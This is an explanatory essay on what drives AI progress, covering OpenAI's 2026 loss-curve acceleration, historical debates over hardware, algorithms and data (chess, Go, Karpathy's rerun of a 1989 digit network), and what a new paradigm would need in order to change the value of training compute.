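The sceptics described OpenAI's position in 2024 fairly accurately but wrongly treated it as permanent. The losses also give little support to their explanation. If a shortage of text had been holding OpenAI back in 2024, the loss should not have fallen so far in 2026, unless OpenAI had found or made much more text or learned to use it better.

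### How solid the acceleration is

In an analysis by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. The sevenfold increase is uncertain because the second line rests on only a few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives the range of estimates as four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

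Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A loss of 0.90 with the new tokenizer would then be equivalent to 0.81 with the old one. GPT-4o would have been a clear advance on GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch would disappear. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

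A more serious limitation is that the test set consists of code. A developer can lower its loss on code by putting more code into the training mix, and Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. The curve is therefore weak evidence of how well the models predict ordinary prose, where a shortage of human writing would show up first.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, provides a partial check. It was measured on different data from OpenAI's, so only the curves' shapes are comparable, not their levels. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That earlier fall counts against the idea that progress stalled across the whole field in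 2024, and makes the stall look more like a problem at OpenAI.

### More compute, better methods, or both

Both companies plotted loss against date. A lower loss could come from a bigger run, a better algorithm, better data or any mixture of these, so the curves can't show directly whether compute has become more valuable.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much extra compute alone lowered the loss. By Epoch AI's estimates it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase had lowered the loss by the same amount, reaching a loss of 0.76 would have taken about 2,500 times the compute of GPT-4.5, far more than any company has. Most of the later fall must therefore have come from better methods or data, or from fixing whatever made GPT-4.5 use its compute inefficiently.

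In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for those improvements. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could have applied the accumulated improvements together and then quickly run larger and larger models on its existing computers. There was time for this, since about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. gw does not claim to know that it happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

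Another possibility is that AI systems sped up the research. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that another researcher's idea worked only after Codex suggested changes. This may have helped with the later models, but it is a weaker explanation for the start of the acceleration, because the models released around February came from research done when the agents were even less capable.

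gw's account also fits the smoother Anthropic curve better. The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A backlog of improvements can be used only once, so OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly if gw is right, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

There is also no break in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, where one might expect the acceleration to appear. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long written answers as well as in how well they predict text. OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of long answers in some periods and in text prediction in others, so their overall scores could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its reports.

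Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. That would help, but new and old models on the chart would still differ in both size and method. Davidson (2026) describes a cleaner test in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, using invented numbers. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train its best model one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and would have needed 10^26 to match the new model with the old methods. The new methods then seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. But some methods work better in larger runs, so the company should also train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the new methods reduce compute by a factor of 2.5 at the old scale, and the rest of the 3.3 appeared only because the company also had more compute. Davidson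 has asked AI companies to publish figures of this kind.

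## Hardware, algorithms, data or money: competing explanations of the change

Researchers were already arguing in 1976 about whether AI needed faster machines or better methods. That May, Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, claimed in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the field's computers were about a million times too slow. He based this on an estimate of how much computation human vision requires. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he estimated that the brain applies around a thousand simple operations to each image. Together, these give 10 billion single-pixel operations per second. A PDP-10, a common laboratory computer, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels, which made it 1.6 million times slower than his estimate for the brain.

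Moravec believed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. He compared this to flight, where a strong enough engine will get almost any shape off the ground, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He thought electronics could supply the missing computing power within a decade.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, probably wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply stored among his files later that month. He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubted that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He pointed out that by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer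 time, so if he had a vision method that was merely slow, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

This is a good test of a method that is already fully worked out. It is a less fair test of methods that must learn from thousands of images, and of Moravec's other point, that faster machines would let researchers try many more ideas.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program during a single project, when the amount of compute is roughly fixed. But compute keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it win in the long run. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and cited chess, Go, speech and vision as examples. Speech recognition improved, he wrote, when compute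 became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Unlike Moravec, he did not claim that the right methods already existed, so much of his argument is compatible with the view that better algorithms were what had been missing.

The success of statistical speech recognition also supports two explanations, compute and data. Sutton counts the field's turn to statistics as a victory for compute. But according to Communications of the ACM, IBM's speech group also relied on 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. By 1984 IBM's system could handle a vocabulary of five thousand words, though it took a mainframe all night to process each sentence.

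Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea may win "because it is suited to the available software and hardware", even if it is no better than its rivals. A similar argument applies to budgets, since a well-funded mediocre idea may beat a good one with no funding.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Machines were too slow | An old method does well on a modern machine |
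| Algorithms needed repair | An old method still does badly on a modern machine, and a new method does well on an old one |
| Data were missing | An old method does much better with more examples |
| Chips or budgets chose the winner | Rival methods do as well with suitable chips and equal money |

Hardware, algorithms, datasets and budgets all improved over the same decades, so the late success of neural networks is compatible with each explanation. Comparing two tasks on similar machines, or repeating an old experiment and changing one thing at a time, is more informative.

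### Chess and Go

A chess program tries out sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula that mostly counts pieces. A ply is one move by one player. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four plies ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much a chess program improves when it looks further ahead. He had his program Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less deeply. In experiments covering depths from three to nine plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points in the results published in 1982 and 217 in those published in 1983. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player 200 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent.

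Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that each of these matches had only 20 games. By his method, a score of 16 to 4 is compatible with a true advantage of about 90 to over 600 points. He played 14,650 games between versions of a commercial program, Fritz 6, and found that the gains did shrink with depth.

| Search depth in plies | Elo gain | Games won by the deeper version | Games drawn |
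|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% |

The extra ply still helped at every depth. Chess programmers therefore had a rough forecast of the returns to compute decades before anyone had one for language models. When the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned its hardware, they expected every tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points.

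The long-run record is close to that figure. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's creator.) They found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and that differences in compute accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. They attribute the other 12 per cent to factors such as better algorithms, but the true share is probably larger. Newer programs had both faster machines and better methods, so some of the improvement attributed to compute came from the methods. They also cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. However, programmers could test and tune the modern program on much faster machines, so its efficiency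 is partly due to later hardware.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* describes decades in which the search methods that had succeeded in chess and checkers failed in Go. Go has a much larger search tree, with about 130,000 possible positions after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess. Unfinished positions were also hard to judge, because all stones are worth the same and it may take dozens of moves to settle whether a group of them survives. Nobody had a quick formula that judged these positions well, so a deeper search mostly gave the program more unreliable scores to compare.

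In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which does not need such a formula. It repeats four steps thousands of times before each move.

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the positions already in the tree.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. From there, play the game to the end with random or nearly random moves, and see who wins.
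4. Update the record of wins for every position along the path.

In a version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, "most promising" means the move with the highest value of

wins/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 games and another 12 of 20. Both have won 60 per cent, but with c = 1 their values are 0.82 and 1.09, so the program tries the second move next, because it knows less about it. If that move then keeps losing, the program soon goes back to the first.

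The rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game, so the program no longer depends on a person's formula for judging unfinished ones. Each extra simulated game makes the estimated chances of winning more accurate and extends the search tree along the moves that look best. With unlimited simulations, the Kocsis and Szepesvári version is certain to find the best move. More compute reduced an error that had remained when programs searched deeper with a poor formula.

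Gelly and Silver added two improvements in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (2011), and their program MoGo became the first to reach master level on a small 9-by-9 board. Winning on the full board took much more compute and another change of method. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Neil Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo had 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

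In their Go data, ten times the compute was associated with 246 more Elo points, almost the same as in chess, but compute accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation. This fits the idea that changes in method mattered more in Go. However, the Go ratings are also less precise, because the team had to convert many of them from human ranks and handicaps. The similar averages don't show that compute was equally useful before 2006, since the programs with the most compute also had the newest methods.

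The explanation that machines were too slow works best when people already have a procedure that becomes more accurate with more computation. Weather forecasting is another example. Forecasters know the equations and solve them on a grid of blocks of air, and halving each dimension of the blocks takes eight times the compute. In the same study, ten times the compute was associated with temperature forecast errors about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. Go programmers had no comparable procedure until 2006.

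### Rerunning 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun's group had trained in 1989. The original run took three days on a workstation, but his laptop finished in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. He then added later inventions one after another without changing the network's size, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
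|---|---|
| LeCun's group, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| Also with a modern optimiser | 72 |
| Also with slightly shifted copies of the digits | 43 |
| Also with dropout and ReLUs | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291 | 54 |
| All the modern methods and 50,000 digits | 24 |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 per cent of the errors. They required nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. LeCun's group could have trained for that long, so on this task it lacked ideas more than computing time. Extra compute would have been of little use without those ideas, since Karpathy found that training the original version for longer did not help much. Shifting the digits and using dropout made the extra passes worthwhile by keeping the network from memorising its examples.

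More data alone removed about a third of the errors, but using it would have been harder in 1989, even if the labels had been free. Karpathy trained on the 50,000 digits for 100 passes, processing about 30 times as many examples as the original run. This would have taken three months on the old workstation.

Better methods alone removed 50 errors and more data alone removed 28, but together they removed only 58. They partly substitute for each other here because both reduce overfitting. Each also needed a longer training run, so compute complements both.

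The experiment has limits. The original digits are lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits, and his copy made fewer errors than the 1989 network even before he changed anything. He also watched the test errors as he chose his changes, which makes the changes look somewhat more effective than they were. He kept the network small, and after these changes he had few easy improvements left. He expected further gains to need a larger network, which would have required a bigger computer in 1989.

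Cireşan's experiments with plain neural networks support the hardware explanation. Ordinary backpropagation did very well once a graphics card made long training runs practical, though training on newly distorted images of digits was also essential.

### How much less compute AlexNet would need

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI retrained popular image classifiers released after AlexNet and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It took 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much arithmetic per pass. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the computation about 11 times cheaper.

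The 44-fold gain is sensitive to details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The later designs also depended on earlier techniques such as batch normalisation. Hernandez and Brown made a few attempts to train one efficient network, ShuffleNet, without it, and the network learned nothing.

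They also estimated that between 2012 and 2018, training compute for the largest AI experiments rose 300,000-fold and better algorithms made each operation about 25 times as productive, for a combined factor of 7.5 million. The table splits the growth in compute into two parts, assuming that chip performance doubled every two years.

| Source of growth, 2012 to 2018 | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
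|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 8 | 13% |
| Larger budgets and more chips working in parallel | 37,500 | 67% |
| More efficient algorithms | 25 | 20% |
| Total | 7.5 million | 100% |

By this measure, money was far more important than algorithms, but the measure leaves out much of what algorithms did. It starts with AlexNet, so it omits whatever made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the methods behind new abilities may be worth a factor of 100 or more in compute. This gain would go unobserved because nobody pays to reach the same result with the old methods. They call this limitation critical when comparing hardware with software. Using many chips in parallel is also partly a scientific achievement.

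The table shows why developers used more compute, but not why the extra compute improved their models. Before residual connections, using more compute to train a deeper network could produce a worse model.

### Objections to Sutton

Sutton's examples are all successes. Many other general methods improved with more compute for a while and then stopped, including random forests, kernel machines with fixed features, and tables of word counts. All of them learn from data, so the advice to "use learning" would not have helped a researcher in 1995 choose among them. Sutton could reply that he recommends only methods that keep improving with more compute. But researchers often could identify those methods only by trying them at scale, and the better long-term choice could look worse at small scale.

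The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two pieces of research that look for evidence beyond Sutton's examples. A study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference found strong support for his principles. A comparison in reinforcement learning found that general techniques for stabilising training beat techniques designed specifically for that field. The second result supports Sutton's preference for general methods, but those general techniques are fixes to an algorithm.

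Another objection is that people still design large parts of successful systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised it in *A Better Lesson*, published within a week of Sutton's essay. He pointed to convolution, an assumption about images that people build in before training starts. Attention is also a human design, and in the MIT study of algorithmic progress, the move from LSTMs to attention-based transformers accounted for most of the measured gain.

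Sutton had conceded part of this, writing that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The best reply is that these assumptions are few and broad compared with hand-written rules for finding edges or parsing sentences, and that even these matter less as data grows. When Karpathy tried a tiny transformer on the 1989 digits, it could not match the convolutional network. Google's 2020 Vision Transformer also did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's million or so images, but better after pretraining on 300 million. In an account reposted by New Savanna (2026), a vision researcher described spending months at Oxford designing specialised networks, until a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat them in early 2021.

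Built-in knowledge is most valuable when data and compute are scarce, which is close to what Sutton said. His essay is less helpful on where the lesson stops applying. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) accepts that scaling continues to work best, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue.

### Did the chips choose the winner?

Hooker's main example is the long delay before researchers accepted deep networks. Ordinary processors, which moved data through a narrow channel to memory, were poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Special neural-network chips appeared in the late 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they were too expensive to keep improving. Graphics chips had such a market because of video games. Software also contributed to the delay, since until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used Lisp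 and Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that AlexNet took several months of programming in 2012, work that can now be done in about a dozen lines of code.

Hardware explains only part of the delay. Better starting weights and ReLUs needed no new hardware, and neither did the changes that would have improved the 1989 digit network. Suitable chips also can't explain why deep networks beat kernel methods on photographs. Kernel solvers run well on graphics processors too, but faster arithmetic did not give kernel methods better features.

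The argument is stronger for choices between kinds of neural network. Hooker discusses capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication, which made them harder to test at scale. This doesn't show that they would otherwise have beaten convolution, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text, now that chips increasingly suit transformers.

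LSTMs are a better test because researchers later adapted them to the hardware. The parallel version, xLSTM, did better than transformers of equal compute in its developers' tests, so transformers may dominate partly because they suited the chips of 2017. Saphra and colleagues point out that researchers can also design algorithms for future hardware and create demand for new kinds of chip.

Money alone has a poor record of producing lasting progress in AI. In the 1980s, governments spent heavily on expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, but the boom collapsed without producing a method that kept improving with more compute. The revival of neural networks began mostly outside the leading AI laboratories, and AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards. The largest budgets came after neural networks had started to work.

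### How the explanations fit together

Slow machines explain most of the delay in chess. In deep learning, the evidence suggests that better algorithms changed the returns to compute, because before the algorithmic fixes a larger network was often no better than a smaller one, or even worse, however long it trained. Data mattered nearly as much, since even with those fixes a network stops improving if it has too few examples. Cheaper chips and larger budgets then determined how much compute developers could use, and they account for most of the growth in training compute after 2012.

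Assigning precise percentages of the credit to hardware, algorithms, data and money would be misleading, because the value of each depended on the others. Faster machines also helped researchers find algorithmic fixes. For example, residual connections solved a problem that appears only in networks far deeper than anyone could comfortably train in 1989, so researchers then had little reason to look for them.

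No one has yet trained a large network on ImageNet with modern compute but only the methods of 1989, including the activation function and starting weights used then. LeCun's group had already chosen both with some care, so the network might do better than people who blame the algorithms of the time would expect. If it came close to AlexNet, that would considerably strengthen Moravec's side of the argument.

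## What a new paradigm would need in order to change the value of compute

New algorithms have raised the returns to compute before, and future ones could raise or lower them. Several well-known researchers expect a change of method as large as the move to deep learning. They disagree about how it would affect the value of compute, partly because they have different kinds of change in mind.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

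Suppose someone invents a method that matches today's best models with 10^23 FLOP of training compute instead of 10^26. The effect on the value of compute would depend on how well the method performs when developers train with 10^26 FLOP.

A new method may barely improve with more compute. Extra compute did little for support vector machines trained on a fixed set of handwritten digits, because once the solver had found the best boundary, a faster computer only found it sooner. If the new method were similar, a company with a thousand times as many chips as its rivals would have almost no advantage in training.

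A method that needs little compute could still gain a lot from more. If a new method needed a thousandth of the compute and the loss kept falling with the old exponent, 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10^29 with the old method. Each further tenfold increase would remove the same share of the reducible loss as it does now, so developers would have as much reason to buy chips as before.

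A new method could also gain more from compute than today's methods do. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute removes 11 per cent of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.10, it removes 21 per cent, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute instead of a million. Such a method would make large computers more valuable, even if it did worse than today's methods in small runs.

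In the remaining case, compute is plentiful and something else is scarce, such as experience of the real world. Suppose a robot needs a million hours of practice in real kitchens to learn to cook. A hundred robots practising for 20 hours a day would take 500 days. Using ten times as many robots would cut that to 50 days, but using ten times as many chips would not shorten it. Compute can replace real practice only where a simulation is accurate enough. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are short and complete, but nobody can write down complete rules for how everything in a kitchen behaves.

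### Training, experiments and copies

Besides the final training run, developers use compute for experiments to find out how to train the model, and later to run many copies of it for users. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever, that by late 2025 public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

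A new method could make compute less valuable for training a single model but more valuable for running copies of it or testing new training methods. If a highly capable model could train and run on a single consumer graphics card, nobody would need a data centre to train one. But the owner of a data centre with 100,000 such cards could run 100,000 copies, or test 100,000 variations of the training method at once.

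How useful the copies are depends on how much of the work they can do in parallel. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a hundred copies finish it about nine times faster than one, and no number of copies can make it more than ten times faster. Answering separate customers' questions has no such limit.

Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a system more like an eager student than a finished expert, which would learn each job after its release. Patel added that copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned, which people can't do. In that case, the compute used to run the copies would also generate the experience that training lacks.

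### When a steeper curve overtakes an old one

A method with a steeper curve is worth switching to only beyond a certain amount of compute. Suppose the old method's loss is E + A₁ · C^(−a₁) and the new one's is E + A₂ · C^(−a₂), with the same irreducible loss E and with a₂ larger than a₁. The curves cross where

A₁ · C^(−a₁) = A₂ · C^(−a₂)

Multiplying both sides by C^(a₂) and dividing by A₁ gives C^(a₂ − a₁) = A₂/A₁, so the crossing is at

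C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(a₂ − a₁))

Suppose the exponent is 0.05 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one. The curves then cross at the ratio of their constants raised to the power 1/0.05, or 20. If the new method's constant is ten times worse, they cross at 10^20 FLOP. If it is twenty times worse, they cross at 20^20, or about 10^26 FLOP, so doubling the ratio multiplies the compute needed by about a million.

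In 2025, about $200,000 bought 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^20 FLOP costs less than $100 and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. The table shows the new method's reducible loss divided by the old method's, so the new method does better where the number is below 1.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Constant ten times worse | Constant twenty times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.58 | 3.17 |
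| 10^18 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 10^26 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A university group could find the first method with a few cheap runs. The second method would look hopeless to the same group, and it would still be 26 per cent behind in a run that cost about $700,000. Most Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so even a leading company might never train a model with the second method at a size where it performs better.

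The slope gives an earlier clue than the loss itself. Going from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP lowers the old method's reducible loss by 21 per cent and the new one's by 37 per cent. A researcher could notice this long before the curves cross, but she couldn't say with much confidence where they will. If she measures the loss at 10^18 correctly but the exponents actually differ by 0.04 instead of 0.05, the crossing for the method with the worse constant moves from 10^26 to 10^28. The formula also assumes that neither method has a ceiling. A new method that has one could overtake the old method and later fall behind again.

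In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT point out that a shortage of compute makes better algorithms harder to discover as well as harder to use. They advise researchers to measure how an improvement changes with scale, because some algorithms might lower performance in small tests but raise it in large ones.

The transformer did not have this problem. The MIT team estimates its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The fitted curves, extended backwards, meet at roughly 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP, which is far too small for a serious experiment, so anyone who tried a well-built transformer at a practical size would have seen it win. Google's Vision Transformer came closer to having the problem, since it beat convolutional networks only after pretraining on a very large set of images.

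Sutskever doubts that researchers need the largest computers to prove a new idea. He told Patel that AlexNet took two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two GPUs of 2025. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. His examples are also biased, because researchers found these ideas by seeing them work at small scale. A method that beats its rivals only beyond 10^26 FLOP couldn't be among them. Sutskever himself gave a better argument for large computers. He said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but had only enough compute for small demonstrations, which convinced no one.

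### What past shifts had in common

The history suggests that an early crossing is one of several conditions. A new method also has to run well on the chips people already own, train reliably as it gets larger, and have enough data or experience to learn from. It should also remove a limit of the old method that more compute could not have removed. The table compares four past shifts on these conditions.

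| | Neural networks to SVMs, 1990s | SVMs to deep networks, 2012 | LSTMs to transformers, 2017 | Pretraining to reinforcement learning, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage at an affordable scale | equal accuracy on digits, easier to use | 15.3% error against 26.2%, with two graphics cards per network | better translation with a seventh of the compute | much better at maths and code for a modest addition to training |
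| Fit with existing chips | good | good, thanks to video-game chips | better than for LSTMs | good |
| Reliable training at larger size | reliable, but compute grew with the square or cube of the examples | after better starting weights, ReLUs and later residual connections | yes, with shortcuts between layers | after fixes to numerical precision and the loss formula |
| Data or experience | small labelled datasets | ImageNet | text from the web | problems with answers a program can check |
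| Limit removed | training that needed luck and expertise | features fixed in advance | reading one token at a time | learning only from existing text |
| Value of extra compute afterwards | lower | higher | higher, by a disputed amount | higher, for both training and answering |

Support vector machines met the first four conditions about as well as the other methods did, except in how fast their compute grew. Those conditions therefore help explain why people adopt a method, but not how it changes the value of compute. That depends more on which limit the method removes and which one it leaves. Support vector machines removed the uncertainty of training a network, but their features were fixed, so extra compute could improve little. Deep networks brought back the uncertainty, which took researchers years to reduce, but they allowed extra compute to improve the features.

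"Lower" in the first column needs a qualification, because most neural networks of the early 1990s also gained little from extra compute. The field mainly lost interest in convolutional networks, the one kind that could have used much more of it.

Four cases are also a small sample, and all of them are successes. xLSTM, a parallel LSTM, met most of the conditions too, and it beat transformers given equal compute in its developers' tests. But the best-known models are still transformers. A new method's advantage may have to be large before companies will give up years of experience with the old one.

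Reliable training is the hardest condition to judge from outside, because a method can look unusable when only its settings are wrong. Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on batches of more than 128 examples. But other researchers have found settings that make this method work almost as well as Adam, the usual optimiser.

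### What researchers now expect

Many of those who expect a new paradigm start by noting that people learn from far less data than language models do. Sutskever told Patel that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much text as a model trains on but doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have given them one there. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them.

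Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest in bigger runs at low risk because they knew they would get something for the money. He thinks a new age of research has begun, "just with big computers", and he doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform everything. He thinks good ideas are now scarcer than chips, but he still expects the best system to benefit from more compute, particularly when competitors all use similar methods. He also says neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case learning as people do could take a lot of compute.

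OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in the year after that interview, which is evidence that pretraining was not finished. But most of the fall must have come from better methods and data or from fixing earlier problems, not from extra compute alone. This fits Sutskever's view that research had become the main source of progress.

Yann LeCun wants to keep deep learning but not language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first human-level AI may come from within deep learning, while the psychologist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, favours world models, networks that predict how a situation will change after an action. In his design, the network turns each video frame into a list of numbers and predicts the list for a later frame rather than its pixels,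 so it doesn't waste capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, a program tries several sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. If world models can learn from video as well as language models learn from text, data will be plentiful and developers will have a use for more training compute. Planning would also take compute every time the system acts. But the calculation only estimates the supply of data, so it isn't evidence that the loss would fall faster with compute. Much of that video is also repetitive, so a model may learn less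 from a byte of it than from a byte of text.

Richard Sutton proposes that AI systems learn from experience. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is built around this kind of learning.

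In mathematics, compute can produce experience almost without limit because a program can check each attempt quickly, but an agent learning how patients respond to a treatment must wait for them to respond. Sutton's approach could therefore make compute more valuable in some fields and leave it unused in others. This differs from the usual reading of his 2019 essay, that cheaper compute keeps favouring the same kind of method in every field.

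The paradigm that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) would be the greatest threat to the value of training compute. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and takes the human brain as proof that it exists. He sees the cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. He guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. A card that does 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year, roughly one thirty-thousandth of 10^26 operations.

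Byrnes also expects a brain-like system to learn skills on the job, as a new restaurant owner does. To prepare a language model to run a restaurant, a company might instead collect emails and files from many restaurants or build a simulated one for training. Learning on the job would reduce the need for compute and special training data, but learning in a real restaurant would still take time.

Critics object that such a valuable method should have turned up already. But people sometimes overlook useful ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. Limited compute could also partly explain the delay, because training runs as large as some estimates of the computation in a human lifetime have only recently become cheap enough to repeat many times. Critics also point out that several rival network designs perform about as well as transformers, which might mean that they are all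 close to a common limit. But that limit could come from the way people train all of them, and a different way of learning might not have it.

A brain-like method might need little compute and still gain a great deal from more, which is the most important objection to the idea that such a method would make compute less valuable. A child can't read the whole internet, but a program with the same learning algorithm could, and developers could use 10^26 FLOP to teach it to imitate the best human work. The brain is evidence that a small amount of compute is enough for human ability, but we can't tell from it what the same algorithm would do with a thousand times as much, because no brain has ever had that much.

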